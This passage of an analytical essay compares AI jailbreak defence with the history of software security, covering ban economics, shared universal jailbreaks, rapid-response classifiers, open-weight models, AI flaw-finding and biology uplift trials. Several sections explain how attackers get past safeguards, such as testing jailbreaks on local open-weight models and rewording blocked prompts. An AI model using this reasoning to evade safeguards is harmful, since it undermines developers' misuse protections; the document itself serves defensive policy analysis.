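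Bans matter more when a task needs many answers. OpenAI says that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's cost rises exponentially if each exchange needs a separate jailbreak. That is correct if a ban destroys the attacker's progress. In the example, the chance of getting five answers on one account is (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 7,776. But if the attacker can save the work and continue from a new account, the cost rises only in proportion to the number of answers, and the attacker loses an average of 25 accounts to get five answers.

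### Copying

Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, and each attempt with it has a 90% chance of success and a 2% chance of a ban. Anyone who copies it has a 98% chance of getting an answer before a ban, and about a 90% chance of getting five answers on one account. The person who found it may have spent weeks and lost dozens of accounts, but anyone can then use it in a few minutes without any skill.

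If discovering an attack takes effort D and each use takes effort u, then N users together spend D + Nu. When D is seven hours, u is five minutes and N is 1,000, each user's share of the discovery is about 25 seconds. In practice, later users spend only u, because they contribute nothing to the discovery. Only u deters them, but expert hours, brokers' prices and FAR.AI's dollar estimates mainly measure D.

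Exploits are as easy to copy as jailbreaks, as the exploit kits showed, but the owners of the most expensive ones usually keep them scarce. Zerodium demanded exclusive rights to what it bought, and a zero-day that a spy agency used against thousands of people would soon be discovered and patched. People who post jailbreaks for fun or reputation have no such reason for restraint, so a jailbreak as expensive as one of these exploits may be free the next day.

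Attackers can also do much of their searching where no developer can see them. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. Attackers can't be banned for testing on a model they run themselves, so they don't have to risk an account until the attack is ready.

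Timm and colleagues expected jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because developers block the exact prompts that circulate widely. They therefore mostly wrote new versions of the same ideas, which were enough to break the two weaker models. If a developer blocks only the published wording, the next attacker can reword the prompt, which takes far less work than discovering a new jailbreak.

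## Repair after release

A developer that blocks a published jailbreak is repairing a product that people already use, as software makers do when they issue a patch. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues divide the life of a software flaw into stages. To illustrate them with the theatre's booking form, suppose the supplier releases the form in March without the length check. A researcher discovers the flaw in June and tells the supplier privately. In July the supplier publishes a patch and a description of the flaw, a step known as disclosure. One theatre installs the patch in August, and another installs it the following spring. The supplier took only a month to issue the patch, but anyone who read the July announcement could get free tickets from the second theatre until the spring.

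### Slow patching and fast attackers

Attackers now often start before the patch exists. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The average covers only exploited flaws, and a few zero-days that attackers used for months can lower it a lot, so many patches still arrive in time. Most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but equal to only 0.8% of the volume of disclosures.

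Organisations have meanwhile become slower to repair flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on a study by the telecoms company Verizon of how more than 13,000 organisations handled the critical flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack. In 2025 the organisations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. This is partly because the median number of these flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Installing a patch may also mean shutting a system down, and a patch can break something else, so a cautious administrator tests it first.

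### Whether patching uses up the flaws

Each patch closes one hole, so patching makes a program much safer only if the supply of holes is limited. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that the evidence for such a limit was too weak to justify the effort researchers put into finding holes.

Suppose a researcher has just discovered a flaw. Reporting it leads to a patch, but it also tells attackers where to look, and they will break into machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. Rescorla calls the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is some probability p that a criminal will find the same flaw later. The criminal would exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before the secret got out and the public wave of attacks followed anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only if

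p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be more than 80%. But p is small if a program contains a vast number of flaws, because two people searching it will rarely find the same one.

Rescorla searched a vulnerability database kept by a US government agency for signs that flaws were running out. In four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0, the rate at which people found flaws showed no clear decline as the software aged. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Serious flaws ran out no faster than minor ones. Even an analysis deliberately biased in favour of patching gave the flaws a half-life of about two and a half years.

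The database was in poor condition, as Rescorla admitted, and often did not record which versions of a program had a flaw. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter therefore worked from the source code. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced each of 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it. The first version they studied already contained 87 of them. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Their model predicted a new report every 20 days at the start of the period and about every 42 days by the end.

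The model also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would mean that there were about 129 to begin with and that about 42 remained after more than seven years of work by an unusually careful team. Half of the old flaws that people found had survived for at least 2.6 years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier paper by one of the pair (Ozment, 2005), had suggested a faster decline, but the larger data set showed that the decline started later and was more gradual.

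Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of effort. This matters because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of people making them. Longer records still support the depletion explanation. Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that both had become more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Patching seems to deplete the flaws in unchanged code, while new code introduces more.

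That condition is hard for AI models to meet, because developers replace them every few months, whereas at least 61% of OpenBSD's code had not changed in seven and a half years. The classifiers around the model and the collection of past attacks used to train them can last longer, so any depletion of vulnerabilities is more likely to show up there. One jailbreak can also be reworded endlessly, so jailbreaks are hard to count, and a repair is worth making only if it blocks a whole family of attacks.

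### Repairing a hosted model

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. It proposed this as an alternative to building a defence that withstands every jailbreak from the start, which nobody had managed.

Peng and colleagues took six known jailbreak strategies and let the defender see a few successful examples of each. In a step they call proliferation, a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each strategy, applying it to different harmful requests. They used the imitations, mixed with harmless requests, to build five defences, and tested each on new attacks using the same strategy, attacks using an altered version the defence had never seen, and ordinary conversations.

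The best defence was an input classifier retrained on the imitations. After one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of attacks using those strategies by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions by 93.6%. It hardly affected ordinary conversations. Filters that search for characteristic patterns of text did nearly as well against the original strategies but much worse against altered ones. Antivirus signatures had the same weakness. Generating more imitations made the classifier much more effective.

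An attacker who keeps trying could still succeed after a 93.6% reduction in the attack success rate. If an altered attack worked half the time before the repair, it would work about 3.2% of the time afterwards, and an attacker making independent attempts would have a 95% chance of success within 92 tries. The altered attacks were also chosen in advance, so these early results don't cover adaptive attacks.

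Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. This may be the weakest part of the plan, because Zhang and colleagues' monitoring method found large-scale misuse that was previously unnoticed. A late response also can't reverse earlier attacks. Anthropic could stop the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign from continuing but couldn't undo the intrusions they had already attempted.

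When a developer does notice an attack on a hosted model, it can protect every conversation as soon as it switches on a new classifier, because the model runs on the developer's own computers. Software makers have always lacked this advantage. The whole repair could in principle take hours, compared with a median of 43 days for the organisations in Verizon's study, but testing also takes time, and the repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 took weeks.

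Hosting also changes Rescorla's calculation. C_pub is large in software because attackers learn of a disclosed flaw before every machine is patched. Rescorla notes in a footnote that finding flaws might be worthwhile if makers could fix them without disclosing them, but that attackers reportedly work out the flaw by studying the patch. Users of a hosted model never receive the patch and can learn only that a jailbreak has stopped working. C_pub is therefore close to zero, and finding and fixing a jailbreak is worthwhile even if few others would have discovered it. The exception is a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, because publishing it would still do harm until every company had blocked it.

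The developer's gain in speed comes with some loss of precision. Retraining, unlike adding a length check to the booking form, can change a model's answers to unrelated requests, and the developer may miss some of these side effects in testing. A new version can also get worse in ways nobody intended. Fable 5.1, for example, gave a harmless response to plainly harmful requests slightly less often than Fable 5 had. Updating a classifier has more limited side effects because it doesn't change the model. The main one is blocking innocent requests, which the developer can measure on past traffic.

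Some misuse is visible only across several exchanges. A person who divides a forbidden task into permitted questions may send nothing that a classifier should block, but someone reviewing a month of their conversations might recognise the project. The developer can then close the account, though a ban deters people only if new accounts are hard to get. Companies that run websites can also review activity and close accounts, but the maker of a program that runs on someone's own computer usually can't see how it's used.

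### Models that nobody can recall

None of these repairs works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can't recall the copies, force an update, monitor conversations or close accounts. It can release a safer version, but the old one will keep working, and so will old jailbreaks, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can add its own classifiers, but a customer who dislikes them can run the model elsewhere.

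Unpatched software is a poor guide to repairing the safeguards of open-weight models after release. People who leave a computer unpatched are usually careless or busy, and they are the ones who suffer if someone breaks in. They would install the patch if it were easy enough, which is why automatic updates worked so well for browsers. Someone who wants an open-weight model to help with a crime doesn't want to install a better safeguard, and may already have trained away the old one.

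How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. In late 2026 the best of them are some months behind the best closed models. So even if a developer perfectly guards a dangerous ability in a closed model, an unguarded model may have a similar ability within a year, unless developers of open-weight models deliberately leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute's argument that safeguards gain time still holds, but the time is short, and repairing the closed model faster does not extend it.

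### Copy protection as a precedent

Copy protection is a closer historical parallel for open-weight models, because the defender also gives the attacker the protected object. Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show them, but every player had to contain a key to decrypt the film. In 1999 programmers published software that decrypted the discs, and the studios could not change the discs or players that people already owned. For Blu-ray, the industry added a way to stop using a leaked key on future releases, but the key could still decrypt discs already sold.

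Encryption normally protects two people who trust each other from a third who has no key. Copy protection has to let a customer watch a film while stopping that same customer from copying it. Refusals in an open-weight model have the same problem. The file contains the dangerous knowledge, protected only by training that anyone who has the file can change. As with a published jailbreak, one skilled person can do the work and share the result.

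The record of copy protection suggests that safeguards of this kind will fail against anyone determined, but there have been partial successes. Makers of computer games earn much of their money soon after release, so protection that lasts a few weeks can pay for itself. The argument for delaying a dangerous ability is similar, although instructions for a weapon, unlike a pirated game, do not lose their value over time. Games that run partly on the maker's servers have been harder to copy because, as with a hosted model, the customer never receives the whole program.

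AI developers have one advantage over film studios. A DVD has to contain the film, but a model doesn't have to contain dangerous material. If a developer filters that material out of the training data, removing the model's refusals will not reveal it. Copy protection is therefore a good precedent for refusals in open-weight models but has little bearing on knowledge that was never in the model.

### AI that finds and repairs software flaws

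AI has begun to change how fast software flaws can be found and repaired. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for systems that would find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of real code. According to DARPA, the teams' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch, at a cost of about $152 per successful task. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

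The results for those 18 differed by language. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Java is memory-safe, while C has been prone to buffer overflows for decades. Six is a small number, but planted flaws may be easier to repair than natural ones.

In 2026 AI models began finding flaws in widely used software much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's Bobby Holley, quoted by Nick R.J., argues that faster discovery favours defenders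 in the long run, because an attacker can profit from months of expensive work to find a single flaw only while defenders can't find it cheaply themselves. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees, provided that defenders can make patches and get them to users quickly.

More than 100 developers worked on Mozilla's repairs, but much of the software that others depend on has only a handful of volunteers to maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

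| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

About one in eight reported flaws has a patch. Anthropic attributes this to a shortage of people to check the findings, report them, and design and deploy the patches.

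*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the criticism with Anthropic's own figures and finds only part of it justified. The public figures leave out flaws that Anthropic's corporate partners find and quietly patch in their own products, so the total number of repairs must be higher.

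The quality of the reports seems to vary by project. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports in one email. Each included steps to reproduce the fault, and pancake found no false alarms. But pancake maintains the program alone and as a hobby. It has more than a million lines of code, and the policy is to fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that the backlog of submissions has forced some vulnerability-reporting programmes to close.

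Rescorla's objection to patching is weaker now that AI makes flaws easier to find. If a defender's model can find a flaw, an attacker with a similar model probably can too, so the chance of rediscovery, p, is higher than it was when two people rarely searched the same code in the same way. Anthropic's ledger provides some evidence of this. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes to mean that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. A higher p makes it riskier to keep quiet about a flaw, but AI can also help attackers turn a published patch into an exploit, which raises C_pub for everyone who installs patches slowly.

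The old estimates of how quickly a program runs out of flaws may also stop applying. OpenBSD's flaws lasted for years because few people had the skill and patience to look for them. If a model can search the same code in days and somebody repairs what it finds, a stable program could lose most of its findable flaws. Programs that keep changing will keep acquiring new flaws, and AI now writes much of the new code. The software record up to 2025 is therefore a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their speed.

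This automation could help jailbreak defence more than it helps software repair, at least for hosted models. One company can have AI generate attacks, retrain a classifier on them and deploy it, without waiting for volunteers to review a patch or for thousands of organisations to install it. The results are harder to check, however, because a test run can show whether a patch has stopped a crash but not whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. If the automated system misjudges harm, it will train the classifier to block the wrong content.

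## Why insecure systems stayed usable

Many organisations take weeks to repair flaws that criminals are already exploiting, yet people go on banking, shopping and booking theatre tickets online. The second premise of the argument from precedent is that software stayed usable although it was never secure. To make this precise, call a system usable if

B > L + D,

where B is the benefit of having the system instead of doing without it, L is the loss from attacks, and D is the cost of defence, including the time people lose to passwords and false alarms. Suppose online booking saves the theatre $30,000 a year in box-office wages. If people steal $600 worth of tickets and the theatre spends $2,000 on security, online booking is well worth having, even with the flaw.

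A system can benefit society as a whole and still ruin a few of its users. The theatre is $27,400 better off, but a customer who has paid for a seat and finds a thief sitting in it has lost an evening.

### What cybercrime costs

In 2011 a report for the UK government estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, or about 1.8% of gross domestic product. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of researchers what anyone knew about the real cost. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues looked for the best available figure for each type of crime, leaving out any that cost the world less than $10 million a year. Where they had only a British or only a global figure, they estimated the other by assuming that Britain makes up 5% of the world economy.

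"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" (2012) estimated that old crimes that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Crimes that the internet had changed, such as payment card fraud, cost a few dollars, and crimes that exist only because of the internet cost less than a dollar. Indirect losses and the cost of defence were much larger, as some of the paper's worldwide estimates show.

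| Type of cost | Worldwide, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Phishing and malware attacks on online banking | 690 |
| Online payment card fraud | 4,200 |
| Antivirus software | 3,400 |
| Companies' general defences | 10,000 |
| Users cleaning up infected computers | 10,000 |
| Consumers' loss of confidence in online payment | 10,000 |

These figures are rough. Anderson and colleagues say the $10 billion for companies' defences is probably right only to an order of magnitude. Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, later summarised the results in a talk, putting the cost per person at tens of dollars for fraud that had moved online, ten cents for new computer crime and about $100 for defence.

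The group repeated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). By then phones had replaced PCs for many people and about half of all property crime was online, but the economic pattern was much the same. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that payment fraud had doubled since 2012. According to Clayton's summary of the findings, which Schneier (2019) reprinted, card sales had grown even faster and the world was still spending more on defence than it lost.

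Both studies recommend spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. The totals alone don't justify this without an estimate of how much an extra dollar of defence saves, since losses may be low only because spending on defence is high. Neither study measures B, though Anderson and colleagues point to the internet's large productivity gains and say that society could come out ahead even if crime became more expensive. People still bank online, which suggests they think the benefits outweigh the risks, although some of them no longer have a branch nearby.

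### The case for muddling through

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko goes further in *Cybersecurity is not very important*, an essay excerpted at length in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019). He disputes experts' decades-old claims that engineers could build truly secure systems and that failing to do so would lead to a "digital Pearl Harbor." He argues that nobody knows how to build a secure system of any real complexity, and that no cyberattack had done as much damage to a large population as Hurricane Maria did to Puerto Rico in 2017. He attributes most of the prominent computer disasters to ordinary bugs and operators' mistakes.

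Odlyzko argues that the danger was smaller than experts claimed, since companies left simple security tools unused for decades without disaster. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that known methods could have prevented most of the damaging attacks, and that companies neglected them because they mostly faced ordinary crime and mistakes. He recommends backups above all, because restoring data is the same job whether a criminal or a solar storm destroyed it.

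Odlyzko does expect a digital Pearl Harbor eventually, and wants governments to prepare for it as they would for an earthquake. His argument is about priorities, so it depends on how bad the worst events could be. Dan Geer, a security researcher, points out that so many parts of society now depend on the internet that they could fail together, and that when a few losses can be that extreme, the average loss depends almost entirely on the rarest events. A long quiet period is weak evidence about such rare events. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year would have a 55% chance of not happening in 30 years. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepts Odlyzko's description of the past but worries that it will stop being true once computers control cars and other machines that can kill people.

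### Why most people escape

Most people ignore much of the security advice they receive, yet most come to no harm in a given year. This is puzzling if a defence is only as strong as its weakest point. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explain it in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) by comparing what an attack costs the attacker with what it earns. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

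Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that potential victims far outnumbered criminals. Two billion people used the internet, so even two million criminals would each have had a thousand potential victims. A criminal who wants money also needs the average gain from an attack, counting failed attempts, to exceed the average cost. One way to achieve this is to attack everybody at once, for example with a mass email, but this is so visible that defenders soon respond. The other is to pick victims individually, which requires finding the few who are worth the effort.

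Suppose a fraction d of people are worth attacking, and the criminal looks for some outward sign of it, such as an expensive address. The sign appears in a fraction t of the worthwhile victims and a fraction f of everyone else. When d is small, the share of worthwhile victims among people with the sign is about d × t/f. If the criminal needs at least a fraction T of attacks to succeed, then

t/f ≥ T/d.

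If one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile victim and an attacker needs to succeed once in 20 attacks, the sign has to be 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among others. For comparison, Herley notes that even after decades of medical research, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to flag a woman with cancer as a woman without it.

Getting into an account is also easier than getting money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful once or twice before the bank notices. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain why stolen bank details reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the balance.

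AI weakens part of this protection. Herley counted personalised phishing emails and elaborate confidence tricks among the attacks that don't scale, because a person had to research each victim. A language model can do that research very cheaply. If it cuts the cost of an attack to a tenth, the criminal can afford ten times as many failures, and the sign in the example only has to be 50 times as common. The criminal still has to get the money past the bank. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that many organisations are poorly prepared for such attackers because they run old software and have too few security staff.

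### Spam

Email shows how useful an imperfect classifier can be. If a filter catches 99 of the 100 spam messages sent to someone each day, that person has to delete only one. Spammers reach a hundredth as many readers and earn correspondingly less. If the filter blocks a legitimate message, the recipient can usually find it in the spam folder.

Email remained useful and most people stopped thinking about spam, even though filters didn't eliminate it and defence was expensive. Anderson and colleagues report that a single botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million. The world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing spam that year. The researchers would have preferred governments to arrest the spammers, but the police and the criminals were often in different countries.

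Spam filtering works well enough because the harm from spam is the sum of many small harms, so halving the spam that gets through roughly halves the damage. A chatbot's classifier might also block 99% of forbidden requests, but how much that helps depends on how much harm the other 1% could cause.

### Attacks that broke the pattern

Software stayed usable because most losses were small, reversible and spread over many people, and because most attackers needed to profit from large numbers of victims. Banks, insurers and backups also absorbed much of the damage. In the United States, the law limits a cardholder's liability for fraudulent charges to $50, and the bank or the shop pays the rest. The police did less to limit the damage, since according to Clayton's summary of the 2019 study, criminals mostly don't expect to get caught and usually aren't.

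Some attacks don't fit this description. In June 2017 Russian military hackers distributed malware called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world within hours. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The attackers wanted to do damage, so the need for profit didn't restrain them, and the losses came all at once. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and its recovery depended partly on luck, because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of an essential directory offline. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because they considered the attack an act of war, and the dispute lasted for years. The US government put the total damage at more than $10 billion. That was about 0.01% of the world's economic output in 2017, so NotPetya supports Odlyzko's view that the economy can survive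 a very bad attack.

Ransomware attacks on hospitals are ordinary crimes for profit, but some of the harm is permanent. Restoring a patient's records from a backup doesn't undo a delay in treatment. In June 2024 criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals continue to use computers because patients would be worse off on average without them.

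Targeted spyware harms very few people. Phones are worth having for nearly everyone, partly because buyers save the most expensive exploits for important targets. If a hostile government uses spyware to identify a journalist's source, the journalist can't reverse the loss, and the source may go to prison. For that journalist, L may well be greater than B. The second premise is therefore true for society as a whole and for most individuals, but false for some of the people powerful attackers target.

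### From fraud to mass casualties

AI-assisted fraud is similar enough to older fraud for the precedent to apply. AI may write the message or imitate a relative's voice, but the fraud still ends in a payment that a bank can delay, question or sometimes reverse. Losses may grow greatly, but banks can respond by spending more on fraud controls.

Harassment fits this pattern less well. People who make fake sexual images of a classmate aren't doing it for profit, and nobody can reliably remove the images once they have spread. Insurance and backups don't help the victim. But each failure harms only one or a few people, so a safeguard that blocks most attempts prevents most of the harm. Like a spam filter, it is worth having even if it often fails, though each failure is far more serious than a missed spam message.

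Mass-casualty weapons are different because a single failure could be worse than all the others combined. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts to get complete help with a forbidden task has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%. If each success costs a fraud victim $1,000, this improvement reduces the expected loss over the 100 attempts from $1,000 to $100, which a bank can easily refund. But a 10% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people would be intolerable, and no insurer could compensate for it.

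That comparison exaggerates the danger by assuming that help from a chatbot leads directly to an attack. The person would also need materials, equipment, skill and persistence. If only one in 1,000 successful jailbreaks led to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, then with a 0.1% success rate, the chance of an attack from the 100 attempts would be about 1 in 10,000. At a million deaths, the expected toll would be 100, still enough to justify a large effort at prevention. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the real one depends on how much AI adds to what people can already do, which researchers call uplift.

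### Measuring uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on uplift in a real laboratory. The experiment randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so this second group had roughly the access a successful jailbreaker would get.

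Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

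The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

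The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does count against a very large effect on novices. The trial also shows that a few beginners could complete the core tasks with only the internet. However, the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and the tasks were separate exercises, some simplified.

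Participants' difficulties suggest why high scores on biology tests did not lead to more success in the lab. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't easily spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group's trust in the models fell over the eight weeks.

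Only some of these obstacles are likely to last. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are several generations old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, and such errors were one of the main problems in the trial. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says leading models are becoming more useful across the whole process, including troubleshooting in the laboratory and getting past the screening of DNA orders. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology. These are judgements about what models can do, and only another trial with current models would show how much of that ability a novice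 can use. A trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer, might gain more than the participants did.

### Defences outside the model

If software survived because society absorbed its failures, AI developers may be putting too much effort into the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. Their best example is phishing, where an email may only ask an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never processes. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary business emails. Scanners that check attachments and links work regardless of who or what wrote the message, and engineers have been improving them for decades.

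Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model certain never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions, because most of what a bioterrorist would ask is about biology in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they propose defending against the later stages of an attack instead, for example by controlling the purchase of materials. They still think refusals are useful for slowing down casual attackers. They also make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

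The argument is persuasive for phishing, where the defences outside the model already exist and an occasional failure is tolerable, but less so for biological weapons. Refusals shouldn't have to work every time, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that of email scanners either. Narrow classifiers like those on Claude Fable 5 could reduce the danger, though not remove it, while still allowing most questions about biology. Cullen O'Keefe argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some measures work best in the model and others outside it, so a general rule against either is unhelpful.

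Defences outside the model may also come too late. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment before the money leaves, but the Belfer Center says public health systems often identify an outbreak after it has begun to spread. It recommends faster detection through methods such as wastewater testing. *AI is not normal technology* objects to the precedent more generally, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they won't necessarily continue to resemble those of earlier technologies.

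In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier tools that found software flaws far faster than any person could. Anyone could download those tools for free, and defenders came to rely on them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. They argue that restricting the most capable AI models would gain only months before open-weight models caught up. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* also argues that stopping sophisticated users from misusing models is impractical, and favours managing the consequences.

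Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition to the internet was painful. For a time, teenagers could take major websites offline. They also admit that governments have done little to strengthen the hospitals, schools and power grids that AI-assisted attackers could threaten, or to make biological attacks harder to carry out. Software's defenders, by contrast, had decades to develop fraud controls and spam filters while most failures were still tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, and a few months' delay would be more valuable if governments used it to strengthen infrastructure and biological defences.

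## How memory-safe languages and isolation changed software security

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that structural changes removed whole classes of flaw, which patching could not do. Memory-safe languages are the best-documented case. They have nearly eliminated memory errors from new code, but older code still contains many, and patching removes those only gradually. Hospitals and power grids would be harder to attack if their software had fewer of these errors.

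### How a language prevents memory errors

Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) distinguishes spatial from temporal memory safety. Spatial safety means that a program stays within the memory allotted to it. The theatre's booking form violates it when the ninth letter of Ms Featherstone's name overwrites the ticket count. Temporal safety means that a program uses a piece of memory only while it still belongs to the data it was allotted for. Suppose a customer cancels, and the program releases her slots and gives them to the next customer, but one part of the program still has the old slot numbers. When that part credits her refund, the money goes to the next customer instead. Programmers call this error use-after-free.

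Bounds checks provide spatial safety. The language stores each buffer's length and checks every access against it, so the booking form would stop with an error at the ninth letter. Ms Featherstone couldn't book a seat, but nobody would get free tickets. C programmers can write such checks themselves, but they can easily get them wrong. Microsoft describes a flaw in its Edge browser where the code correctly checked a position in a piece of text, but a later step could change the text's length before the program used that position. Moving the check would fix the flaw, though Microsoft warns that a simple reorganisation of the code could bring it back.

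Garbage collection prevents use-after-free by releasing memory automatically, so programmers don't have to. The language periodically looks for memory that no part of the program can still reach, and recycles only that. The cancelled customer's slots would stay reserved for as long as any part of the program referred to them. But the search takes time and extra memory, and it can pause a program at a bad moment, so people who wrote operating systems mostly didn't use it.

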